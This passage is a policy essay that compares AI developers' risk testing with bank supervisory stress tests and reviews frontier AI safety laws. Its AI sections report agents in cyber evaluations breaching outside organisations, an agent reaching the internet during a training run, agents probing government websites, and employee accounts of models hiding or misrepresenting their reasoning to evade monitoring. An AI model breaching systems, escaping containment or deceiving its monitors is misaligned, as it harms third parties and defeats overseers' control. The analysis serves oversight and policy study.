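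In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind raised the possibility of pausing development if a model reached a warning threshold before protections were ready. In February 2025 the company added that whether it adopted the protections might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Meta promised in its framework that month to stop developing a model if it could not reduce a critical risk. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that all four companies had weakened or dropped their pledges, and called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

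### What a test is worth if nobody acts on it

A test prevents harm only if a bad result changes what someone does. Suppose a company thinks its new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Releasing a safe model brings in $2 billion, releasing a dangerous one does $10 billion of harm, and holding the model back brings in nothing. Without a test, releasing is the better choice because it is worth $800 million on average (0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 10, in billions).

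Suppose a test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly fails 5% of safe ones. If the company holds back every model that fails, it releases a safe model 85.5% of the time and a dangerous one 2% of the time. This policy is worth $1.51 billion on average, $710 million more than without the test. The test adds nothing if the company would release the model whatever the result, and about $178 million if it would act on only one bad result in four.

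The company may have little reason to hold back a model that fails the test. If it pays for only a tenth of the harm, releasing the model earns it slightly more on average than holding it back. Even an accurate test worth $710 million to society then has no value to the company, because it would release the model whatever the result. A binding promise to pause after a failed test would correct this by requiring the company to hold the model back even when releasing it would earn more.

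Anthropic's two main arguments for weakening the promise also fit this example. If the test wrongly failed half of all safe models, 80 dangerous and 450 safe models out of 1,000 would fail. Releasing all 530 would bring in $900 billion and do $800 billion of harm, so even a company that counted all the harm would ignore the result. The test is also worth less if a rival will release a similar model anyway. If holding a model back prevents only a quarter of the harm, the original, more accurate test is worth $110 million.

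Better tests would help with the first problem. To solve the second, companies need some assurance about what their rivals will do. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would push for common international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

A company can also release a model with safeguards instead of releasing it unprotected or holding it back. Safeguards usually cost less than a pause, so it can make sense to add them on weaker evidence. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it turned on stronger protections against biological and chemical misuse without being sure they were necessary. Anthropic says its policy led it to develop those protections, which is evidence that a written commitment can make a company act before a disaster.

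If a strict promise means that a bad result would stop everyone's work, staff have a reason to avoid one, as the bankers did before 2008. Under the new policy, Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and it says it will acknowledge when it thinks a model poses a significant risk. It may find this easier to admit if doing so does not force it to stop work. The reports would then be more candid, but they would make people safer only if someone acted on them.

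### The incidents and the pauses

Anthropic did not notice the first of its breaches, which happened in April 2026. On 5 July, OpenAI began responding to a breach of its research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Discloses the breach |
| 23 to 24 July | Anthropic | Suspends its cyber evaluations, reviews past tests and finds three breaches |
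| 30 July | Anthropic | Publishes what it found |
| 7 August | OpenAI | Says it cannot rule out that its coming model Astra has critical cyber capabilities, and slows its development |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Announces a two-week pause in some training and keeps its largest planned run on hold |
| 1 September | OpenAI | Rates Astra critical and describes the safeguards for its release |
| 20 September | OpenAI | Stops a training run after an agent reaches the internet, then widens the pause |
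| 1 October | OpenAI | Ends the pause |
| 18 November | OpenAI | Publishes its new safety measures |

Anthropic began its review after learning of OpenAI's disclosure and identified all three breaches by the next day, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. A review that took about a day could have revealed the April breach months earlier. State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* reports that, according to Anthropic, two of the three organisations had not noticed the breaches, so the victims were not a reliable source of feedback either. Whether a model being tested for cyberattack has reached real systems is a fairly obvious thing to check, though Anthropic could reply that it did not know what to look for until OpenAI's disclosure.

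OpenAI monitored its models, but in the wrong places. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, which was employees' use of its frontier models and its main training runs. It had not monitored every run in which a model could use tools.

The July breaches also show a risk of catastrophe testing. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI had deliberately turned off safeguards for the test, and that Anthropic's models ran without the monitoring it uses on public versions. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company did this to test the full extent of the cyber risks. Testers learn little about what a model could do if it keeps refusing. But better elicitation requires stronger containment, so a company that funds elicitation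 without the containment it requires has underfunded the test.

OpenAI's response to Astra is the best evidence against the claim that organisations act only after feedback. The model played no part in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI tightened security because of its own preliminary test results, and its framework already required protections during the development of a critical model. But the decision came only 17 days after the company disclosed a serious breach, which weakens the evidence. Without that breach, OpenAI might have found it easier to treat an uncertain result as reassuring.

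OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that the model met the critical threshold and needed stronger safeguards, and it later released the model as GPT-6 Astra. This may have been sensible if the safeguards work. But it means that the highest rating in OpenAI's framework leads to stricter protections and a delay, and does not by itself prevent a release.

### A second failure after the first repairs

The measures that OpenAI announced in August did not prevent the September incident. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet", the company wrote, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It had also assumed that its monitoring would detect any model that gained access, which it did within 15 minutes. A person began to investigate three minutes later.

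OpenAI then took about two and a half hours to stop the run. Under the procedure it had described in August, staff were supposed to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. They seem to have missed that deadline well beyond the limit. Detection had improved since July, when OpenAI's monitoring failed to flag what its agents were doing, but people still hesitated to stop the work.

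On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the incidents did not appear to expose any nonpublic information. Hours after the disclosure, the company announced a general pause, to last until it was confident that it had additional safeguards. It expected to have to "hit pause" again.

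Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were by then investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The total means little unless we know how serious the incidents were. But by Feynman's reasoning about the shuttle, frequent small failures are a sign that a large one is more likely than the lack of a disaster suggests.

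### What the companies changed

The clearest change is in containment. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company now trains its frontier models without an internet connection and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. It monitors everything those models produce in research and automatically stops work if a model reaches the internet. A central control system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

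The 35 seconds cover only the time the system takes to carry out an order, while the two and a half hours in September also include the time people took to give it, so the two figures are not directly comparable. The automatic stop is therefore probably the more important improvement, at least for the failures it can detect.

OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored, and said the security changes had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. A company that saw the incidents only as a public relations problem could have spent less on its response.

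OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies in aviation and nuclear power already write them. A safety case requires those who want to proceed to show why doing so is safe, whereas NASA's managers asked engineers to prove that Columbia was in danger. The safety case also lists its assumptions, so when something goes wrong, investigators can see which one failed, as OpenAI could in September.

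OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of this kind. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse than aircraft or reactors. A developer that writes and judges its own safety case can still overlook an assumption or accept weak evidence for it.

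The November measures also require a safety review before a model moves from research to ordinary use by employees, and again before public release. The first review fills part of the gap in the companies' earlier testing. A model that employees use can access the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's source code, so OpenAI now tests beforehand whether the model tries to get round restrictions and how easily people can monitor it.

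OpenAI lists outside testing only for the public release of its most capable models. The decision to use a model internally therefore still rests mostly on the company's own tests, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process. The company also says it will investigate any safeguard failure, even one that did no harm. A similar rule could have helped NASA when its shuttles kept returning with foam damage. Any OpenAI employee can propose an incident for publication.

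Less is public about what Anthropic changed. It took responsibility for the fixes, even though an outside partner was involved in the evaluations, and in its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) it encouraged other developers to review their own tests. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), Anthropic also temporarily halted training, strengthened its security and reorganised. In November Anthropic itself said that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security.

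### What many employees still fear

Many employees of both companies do not think these changes are enough. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

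Part of the fear concerns the monitoring itself. Researchers often check a model by reading the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and the sources said that the most advanced models had sometimes hidden this reasoning or written a misleading version of it. OpenAI's safety plan relies on several layers of protection, including a model's own training, containment, filters that block dangerous actions, and monitoring. If each of the four missed one dangerous attempt in ten, and the misses were unrelated, only one attempt in 10,000 would get past all of them. But if a deceptive model could always defeat two of the four, one in 100 would. (These rates are invented.)

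Employees with direct knowledge of the models also told Mills that they feared executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Some people inside and outside the companies want them to keep their most powerful models for internal use, but withholding a model from customers would not have prevented the breach of Hugging Face, because an unreleased OpenAI research model was mainly responsible for it.

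The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are probably more likely to talk to a reporter than unworried ones. But they know about tests that nobody outside the companies can see. If they are right that the companies are withholding models they can't control, then bad test results are influencing some release decisions. The employees worry about whether that will continue once the sales at stake are larger.

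Some outside researchers also doubt the published tests. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, said in late September that models inside the companies had not necessarily gone through much safety testing, and that published evaluations might not represent how the companies used the models. He did not cite a specific case. OpenAI's review before internal use addresses part of this criticism, but outsiders cannot yet tell how often it stops anything.

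### Learning from near misses, or from harm to others

On a favourable reading, the feedback worked. Nobody died, OpenAI stopped valuable work twice, and Anthropic discovered its own breaches because a competitor had disclosed one. OpenAI called the July breach a "warning shot" and published a technical report on it in August, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations. The phrase "warning shot" presents the breach as a disaster that almost happened, and people who see a near miss that way tend to take more care.

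A harsher reading is that outsiders had to be harmed before either company checked its containment properly. The organisations whose systems the agents entered suffered real breaches, which were near misses only in comparison with something worse. Many of the repairs, such as disconnecting training from the internet and reading the records of past tests, did not depend on anything discovered in July. The companies knew they were testing models for skill at cyberattack, which was reason enough to ask what would happen if a model attacked the test environment.

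The harsher reading fits containment better, because both companies missed failures that fairly simple checks could have found. It does not fit biology, where both had added protections without waiting for an attack. This may be because their frameworks described in detail what to do about a model that could help make a weapon, but covered the danger of running the tests much less. If so, companies can act without feedback when they have already written down a danger and how to respond to it, and are most likely to wait for an accident when they have not.

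The favourable reading also depends on the first accidents being small. These agents left records that investigators could examine, and OpenAI could shut the agents down in a way that nobody could shut down a virus.

### Whether the warnings are good for business

Some critics think the companies also benefit from these warnings. In September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic warned that the most powerful American models were dangerous and called for regulation and independent testing. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, links their campaign to the coming midterm elections and to the money the companies and their investors stood to make from stock market listings. Analysts and former government evaluators told the AP that the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight.

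One example in the report is Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer who resigned that month and publicly called for a pause. The companies, which needed new capital at the time, used the attention to present themselves as cautious market leaders. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of human extinction distracts from present dangers, including the use of AI in weapons that already kill people.

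Anthropic replied that it had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed out that it had just paused training. Both replies are somewhat persuasive, because Anthropic's position predates its plans to sell shares and OpenAI gave up research time. Disclosing that a company's agents have broken into other companies is also unlikely to attract investors, though silence would have been risky once the affected organisations knew.

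The charge is stronger against general warnings about superhuman AI, which are easy to make and imply that the company's product is extraordinarily powerful, than against the incident reports, which contain embarrassing details that others can check. OpenAI has used the July breach to argue for security rules covering every developer and the companies that host or use AI models. Such rules could burden smaller competitors, but a company that sincerely feared a race would ask for much the same thing, so the request doesn't show OpenAI's motives.

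A company's willingness to lose sales is better evidence that it takes warnings seriously. OpenAI's general pause lasted 11 days, probably too short for a rival to take many of its customers. A company would be more convincing if it held back a finished model for months because of a bad test result while a competitor sold a similar one. Anthropic no longer promises to wait in that situation.

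## Bank stress tests run by supervisors

OpenAI and Anthropic choose most of their own tests and decide what counts as a bad result. Banks did the same before 2008 and mostly chose mild scenarios. An obvious remedy is to have someone outside the firm choose the tests, as supervisors in the United States and Europe have done regularly since 2009. An American regulator had already tried this with two huge mortgage companies, but its test failed badly.

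### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from lenders or guarantee them, and by June 2008 they held or backed about $5.2 trillion of American mortgages. In 1992 Congress created a regulator for them, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to use a stress test to set how much capital (shareholders' money that absorbs losses) the two companies must hold. OFHEO took almost ten years to build the test. In a 2002 paper published by Fannie Mae, Joseph Stiglitz and two co-authors concluded that the risk of insolvency was "effectively zero" if the companies met the standard.

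Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed their supervisor's stress test in all 24 quarters up to June 2008. That September the US government declared them insolvent and took control of them, and the Treasury eventually gave them $187.5 billion.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, rebuilt part of the stress test that the regulator OFHEO ran on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The part they rebuilt covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three-quarters of the companies' business. The test estimated whether the companies could survive ten years of bad house prices and interest rates. By law, OFHEO had to relate the severity to the worst losses in any group of neighbouring states with at least 5% of the population. It chose Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in the mid-1980s, and took its house prices from that part of the country. In the resulting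 scenario, prices rose by 2% over the first ten quarters and then fell, ending up 11% below their peak. The early rise mattered because borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan. After 2006, American house prices fell by 18% without rising first.

OFHEO predicted defaults with a model based on loans made between 1979 and 1997, and never re-estimated it. In the older data, a borrower with a deposit of less than 10% was about four times as likely to default as one with at least 40%. By the end of 2008, the ratio had risen to 16. During the crisis, four to five times as many borrowers defaulted as the model predicted.

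Frame and colleagues then calculated when a better test would have shown losses above the legal minimum capital for these loans.

| Default model | House prices in the scenario | Losses exceed minimum capital |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | OFHEO's | Third quarter of 2008 |
| Re-estimated every quarter | OFHEO's | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| OFHEO's original | Actual fall after 2006 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
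| Re-estimated, with extra data such as credit scores | Actual fall after 2006 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

OFHEO could have updated the model with data available at the time, which would have given nine more months of warning. Frame and colleagues don't blame OFHEO for failing to predict how far house prices would fall, which it could not have known.

Even the best version of the test found nothing wrong before 2006, because it counted only loans the companies already held. More than half of the loans that defaulted in 2008 were made in 2006 and 2007. Congress's auditors had advised against including future loans because any assumption about them would be speculative.

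OFHEO had reasons not to change the test. The law required it to publish enough detail for anyone to reproduce the results, so it published every equation, and any important change required a slow public rule-making process. It also depended on Congress for its yearly budget, while the two companies spent $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, its initial 2005 budget made the money conditional on replacing its director. An outside tester has little advantage over an internal one if the firms it tests can threaten it in this way.

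### The American test of 2009

By early 2009 investors did not know which American banks could survive the recession. In February, supervisors began testing the 19 largest, which held two-thirds of the banking system's assets. *The Supervisory Capital Assessment Program* (Federal Reserve, 2009) describes how every bank had to estimate its losses and income for 2009 and 2010 under the same two scenarios, one that followed professional forecasts and one that was worse.

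| | 2009 forecast | 2009 adverse | 2010 forecast | 2010 adverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | −2.0% | −3.3% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Unemployment | 8.4% | 8.9% | 8.8% | 10.3% |
| House prices | −14% | −22% | −4% | −7% |

More than 150 supervisors, examiners and economists checked the banks' figures, asked for more data and compared the banks' estimates with their own. They could see when one bank expected far smaller losses than its rivals on similar loans, a comparison no bank could have made by itself.

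They then worked out how much capital each bank would have left at the end of 2010. Common equity, the capital that absorbs losses first, had to be at least 4% of the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier assets count for more. (A broader measure of capital had to reach 6%.)

The Federal Reserve (2009) published the results for each bank in a second paper on 7 May. Bank of America began with $74.5 billion of common equity. In the adverse scenario it would lose $136.6 billion, of which it had already written off $13.3 billion. Its income and reserves, also $74.5 billion, would absorb part of the rest. That would leave about $26 billion of equity, roughly $40 billion less than 4% of its risk-weighted assets (about $65 billion). The supervisors put the shortfall at $46.5 billion after allowing for items such as taxes and dividends on preferred shares. Asset sales and other changes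 since December had already covered part of this, so the bank had to raise another $33.9 billion.

In the 2009 US stress test, supervisors estimated that the 19 largest bank holding companies would together lose about $600 billion if the recession deepened. Nine had enough capital, and the other ten needed a combined $75 billion more. Those ten had a month to write a plan for raising it and six months to carry out the plan. The Treasury had promised to provide any capital they could not raise from private investors.

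In November the Federal Reserve (2009) announced that nine of the ten firms had met their capital targets, mostly by selling new shares and converting preferred shares into common ones. GMAC, a car-loan company, was expected to use a separate government programme. Ross, Rhee and Metrick explain in *Guarantees and Capital Infusions in Response to Financial Crises C* (2015) that no firm used the fund the Treasury had set up for the test. Banks may not have needed it, or may have feared the stigma of using it.

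### What made investors believe the results

The adverse scenario was not very severe. The Federal Reserve estimated a 10% to 15% chance of an outcome at least as bad, based on forecasters' past errors and stated uncertainty. Unemployment in 2009 was 9.3%, slightly higher than in the scenario, but unemployment in 2010 was lower than in the scenario and house prices fell much less.

European supervisors used harsher assumptions about growth than American supervisors did, but were less successful. *Credibility and Crisis Stress Testing* measures each scenario by how far growth fell below the forecast, relative to its usual variation. The shortfall was one standard deviation in the American test, and between 1.3 and 1.9 in the European tests of 2009, 2010 and 2011. Yet Ireland asked for a bailout a few months after the 2010 test, and two large banks, Dexia and Bankia, passed the 2011 test but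 needed major restructuring within months.

The European tests avoided the danger that worried investors most, that governments might default. The 2010 test marked down the government bonds that banks held for trading but not the much larger amounts they held for the long term, according to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011). The pass mark was also widely considered too low. European governments had not agreed on a common fund for banks that failed, so a supervisor who published a large shortfall might have started a panic with no money available to stop it.

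The American supervisors could risk publishing bad news because the Treasury had committed to support the banks. The published results distinguished strong banks from weak ones and were detailed enough for investors to check against what they already knew. In *Stress Testing Banks* (2013), Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, called the test a turning point in the crisis because it gave investors credible information about future losses.

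Financial companies' share prices rose by 19% in the six months after the results. But the government was also guaranteeing bank debt and lending on a huge scale, so we can't attribute the whole rise to the test. Even if the test did calm investors, that doesn't show it was accurate, because an inaccurate but convincing test might have calmed them too.

### How the yearly tests work

The United States made the emergency test routine. Each year the Federal Reserve publishes a severe scenario and uses its own models to estimate how much capital each large bank would lose over nine quarters. The result directly sets the bank's capital requirement. If a bank's capital ratio falls by four percentage points in the test, it must hold roughly four points more than the basic minimum. The extra amount is at least 2.5 points, even if the bank loses almost nothing. The largest banks take the test every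 year and smaller ones every two years.

Bernanke said the scenario should stay severe in good times, when near-term risks look modest, which directly addresses disaster myopia. He also wanted banks to write their own scenarios, since they know their particular risks better than a supervisor does.

The Bank of England's main stress test covers the next five years and now runs every other year. The Bank uses the results to inform its judgement about each bank's capital rather than applying a formula. Since 2017 it has also run exploratory exercises, on subjects such as climate change, that do not set capital requirements. A bank has less reason to hide a weakness in an exercise that can't cost it money directly, and supervisors can try an unfamiliar scenario without having to defend it as the basis for a requirement.

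A reverse stress test starts with a loss and works back to what could cause it. In an invented example, a bank has £300 billion of risk-weighted assets, and its supervisor asks what could reduce its capital ratio by three percentage points, a loss of £9 billion. The bank finds that it would lose £3 billion on mortgages in a deep recession, £4 billion on vacant offices and £2 billion if a large trading partner failed. It then has to consider whether one event could cause all three losses. Starting with the loss prevents the bank from choosing a mild scenario, but it could still choose one so far-fetched that its own failure seems impossible.

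Til Schuermann, a stress-testing specialist writing for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), thinks supervisors should use reverse tests more. He says they are less useful for deciding how much capital a bank needs, because the supervisor chooses the size of the loss in advance. The European Central Bank planned a reverse test on geopolitical risk for 2026, with the same three-point loss.

Schuermann calculates that American banks' common equity rose from $486 billion at the end of 2006 to $2.1 trillion at the end of 2024, or from about 5% of assets to 9%. He considers stress testing the main cause, but international capital rules also became stricter after the crisis, and the two effects are hard to separate. The tests probably prevented some worthwhile loans as well as some bad ones. In 2018 Viral Acharya, Allen Berger and Raluca Roman found that tested banks had reduced their lending, especially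 to riskier borrowers.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion. The bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion the next day, and regulators closed it.

The Federal Reserve had never stress-tested the bank, which had grown quickly and was not due for its first test until 2024. An earlier test would probably not have helped much. The Federal Reserve's only scenario for 2023, published a month before the collapse, assumed a recession with falling interest rates, which would have raised the value of the bank's bonds. Schuermann points out that a supervisor needs at least two scenarios, because rates cannot rise and fall at once. Thinking of a scenario with rising rates did not require unusual foresight, since inflation was already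 high and central banks were raising rates quickly.

The scenario did include a new risk, the fall in demand for city-centre offices after the pandemic. The supervisors were therefore looking for new risks, but they still missed one that was already causing losses.

According to the Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, when the bank's own model showed that it was taking too much interest-rate risk, managers changed the model's assumptions and left the risk mostly as it was. An outside test is meant to prevent this, but it can do so only for the risks it covers.

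The Federal Reserve introduced two exploratory scenarios in 2024, but it still uses only one scenario to set capital requirements. Schuermann would use at least three and average the two worst results for each bank. Ten years before Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, Bernanke conceded that no set of scenarios could cover every risk, and argued that banks therefore need plenty of capital. Extra capital is a good safeguard against most losses, but it may not stop a run once customers have begun to withdraw deposits worth a fifth of a bank's assets in a day.

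### When every bank passes

In 2021 the Bank of England tested British banks against another severe shock on top of the pandemic. David Aikman, a former Bank official writing for the Systemic Risk Centre (2026), calculates that global growth in the first year of the scenario was about seven standard deviations below its historical average. In the test, the banks' main capital ratio fell by only five or six percentage points, and no major bank failed.

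Aikman doesn't believe the result. A shock of similar size hit the world economy in 2020, and markets recovered only after central banks intervened on an enormous scale. He argues that the test left out most of what makes a crisis dangerous, such as the collapse of a large foreign bank or of non-bank lenders. It also assumed that banks knew how long the recession would last. A measure based on share prices suggested that British banks would be £50 billion to £60 billion short of capital in a severe market fall, though he accepts that such measures are imperfect.

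The same comparison with 2020 also partly supports the Bank of England. British banks survived that shock, and central banks would probably intervene again. But if a test assumes a rescue without stating it, supervisors can't learn from the results how much the banks depend on one.

Aikman also thinks supervisors have a reason to avoid bad news. If a test reveals that banks are weak, people will ask why the supervisor allowed it, and officials who may later work in the industry gain little from alarming it. Before the crisis, a banker told Haldane about much the same incentive inside banks. Aikman stresses that he isn't accusing anyone of rigging results. The Bank of England found three banks short of capital in 2016 but none in 2017, and its later announcements were increasingly confident. It described the 2021 test as a "cross-check" on its existing view that the banks were resilient.

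Kevin Dowd, an economist at Durham University, has argued since 2015 that the Bank of England set its pass marks too low and made a weak banking system look strong, so that the tests did more harm than having none. His conclusion is too strong if the tests helped persuade banks to hold more capital. But reassuring results can have practical effects. In December 2025 the Bank of England published another set of results in which every bank passed, and on the same day lowered its benchmark for the capital the banking system needs from 14% to 13% of risk-weighted assets. The banks may well be strong enough for this, but the decision makes it more important that the tests can detect weakness.

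### How much to tell the banks

A bank that knows exactly how the supervisor's model works can buy assets the model treats as safer than they are. OFHEO's model, for instance, had no variable for loans made without proof of the borrower's income. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could buy such loans without the test showing the extra risk, though Frame and colleagues do not show that they bought them for this reason.

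Another reason Bernanke gave for keeping the full models secret was that banks might copy them and stop developing their own. The result would be a "model monoculture" in which everyone made the same mistake. Banks complained that they could not plan for requirements without seeing the full models behind them, and in December 2024 their trade associations sued.

The Federal Reserve has since given way on much of this. In April 2025 it proposed basing each bank's capital requirement on the average of its results from two consecutive years, so that requirements would change less abruptly. In October it published its models in much greater detail and proposed seeking public comment on the models and each year's scenario before using them. In February 2026 it decided to leave the banks' requirements unchanged until 2027 while it revised the models.

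Bankers can reasonably argue that a rule that costs them billions should be open to challenge, and outside experts may find errors. But the changes also recreate some of the conditions that prevented OFHEO from updating its test. The Federal Reserve is much more powerful than OFHEO was and does not need Congress to approve its budget, so it is better able to keep changing its models. It will still face objections from banks, which can now calculate what each change would cost them.

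### What AI regulators could copy

The easiest feature of bank stress tests to copy is giving every company the same test at the same time. AI developers currently choose different tests and report the results in different ways, so nobody can tell whether one company's model is more dangerous than another's or its testers tried harder. A regulator could give several developers the same virology tasks and check how well each had elicited its model's abilities. It could then find the outliers, as American supervisors did in 2009, and publish each company's results with a deadline for fixing any weakness.

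An AI regulator would need to update its tests much more often than a bank supervisor does. OFHEO's model took years to become badly outdated, whereas an AI benchmark can become too easy within a few releases. The regulator would also have to keep some questions secret, since a developer could train a model on published ones, even by accident. Publishing the method and the results would still let outsiders judge whether the test was sensible.

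Reverse stress tests would also be more useful if a regulator ran them across the industry. The regulator could ask every developer how its model might contribute to 10,000 deaths, then compare the answers. If four companies described a route that a fifth had missed, the regulator could ask the fifth to test for it.

AI has no counterpart to bank capital. A bank can add up its losses on mortgages, credit cards and trading in dollars, compare the total with its capital and work out how much more it needs. A model's skill in virology and its tendency to escape from a test environment have no common unit, so nobody can add them up or express a developer's safety shortfall in dollars. A regulator could set a separate limit for each danger, but it would lack the kind of evidence that a century of loan losses gives bank regulators.

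Capital also protects a bank against losses that nobody predicted, because it absorbs losses from any cause. Most AI safeguards work only against particular dangers. A filter that blocks questions about viruses doesn't stop a model from breaking into a computer network. Leaving the right scenario out of a test is therefore a more serious mistake in AI than in banking. Containing a model and being able to shut it down protect against a wider range of dangers, but they stop working once people can download the model.

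The Treasury's promise would also be hard to copy. A bank that failed the 2009 test could get the missing capital from the government and stay open. A government could lend a developer security experts or fund more research, but this help may not make a dangerous model safe within six months. The regulator might then have to keep a valuable product off the market indefinitely, and that prospect could tempt it to set an easier test.

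## Laws that require AI companies to assess catastrophic risk

Laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require large AI developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes how they can meet that duty. None of the main laws on catastrophic AI risk requires all developers to take a common test like the ones supervisors set for banks.

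| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Enforceable since 2 August 2026; signing the Code is voluntary |
| Harm covered | Over 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage | Same as California | Mass casualties or property damage | Serious large-scale harm, with no figure for deaths or money |
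| Compulsory testing | Only what the company's framework promises | Only what the company's framework promises | Only what the company's framework promises | Yes, to the "state of the art" |
| Who checks | State emergency office and Attorney General | Office in the financial regulator, and Attorney General | Independent auditor and Attorney General | The EU's AI Office, which can hire outside experts |
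| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Which risks and companies the laws cover

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first American law on the safety of frontier AI, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before. SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if the harm could come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Harms that build up one user at a time, such as a chatbot's effect on suicidal people,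 therefore don't count, however many people they hurt in total.

The definition also excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere. To apply this exclusion properly, someone would have to compare the model's help with what other sources provide. A human uplift trial makes that comparison, but SB 53 does not require one.

New York copied California's definition of catastrophic risk into the amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026). The EU instead regulates "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, for example to public health, safety or fundamental rights. Fortune (2026) reports that the European Commission, the EU's executive, includes harmful manipulation among these risks, along with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

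SB 53's main duties apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Brookings estimated that this covered about five to eight companies. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than a tenth of that computing, whatever the company's revenue. Both computing thresholds will become less useful as developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing power. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027.

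### Why a published framework sets no minimum

Under SB 53, a framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including dangerous capabilities, outside testers and its own use of its models. New York's law requires the company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. Neither law specifies a test, how hard the testers must try or a result that should stop a release. When a company releases a model, it must publish a summary of the assessments it made under its framework, with their results. It could hardly comply without assessing the model, but a short quiz might be enough if its framework commits it to nothing more.

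Under SB 53, a company can be fined for breaking its own framework or misleading the public about its risks. The threat of fines makes existing promises more reliable, but it gives companies' lawyers a reason to keep new ones vague. A company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause.

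Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to test models that pose systemic risk, regardless of what the company has promised. They must evaluate these models with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", and must try to make them misbehave. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice also agree to draw out a model's capabilities as fully as a likely attacker could. They must bring in independent testers too, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find anyone qualified.

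Tech Policy Press lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta did not sign, so it has to show in some other way that it meets Article 55. The Code sets minimum testing requirements for signatories, but each company still decides how much risk is acceptable.

American legislators have considered stronger duties. An earlier version of SB 53 required outside audits but delayed them until 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law does not require audits. New York's legislature first passed a version of the RAISE Act that required developers to keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*,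 but the amended law dropped this requirement.

In May 2026 Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced another bill in the New York State Senate (2026). It would require the state to write minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028, and those standards could include a minimum amount of testing.

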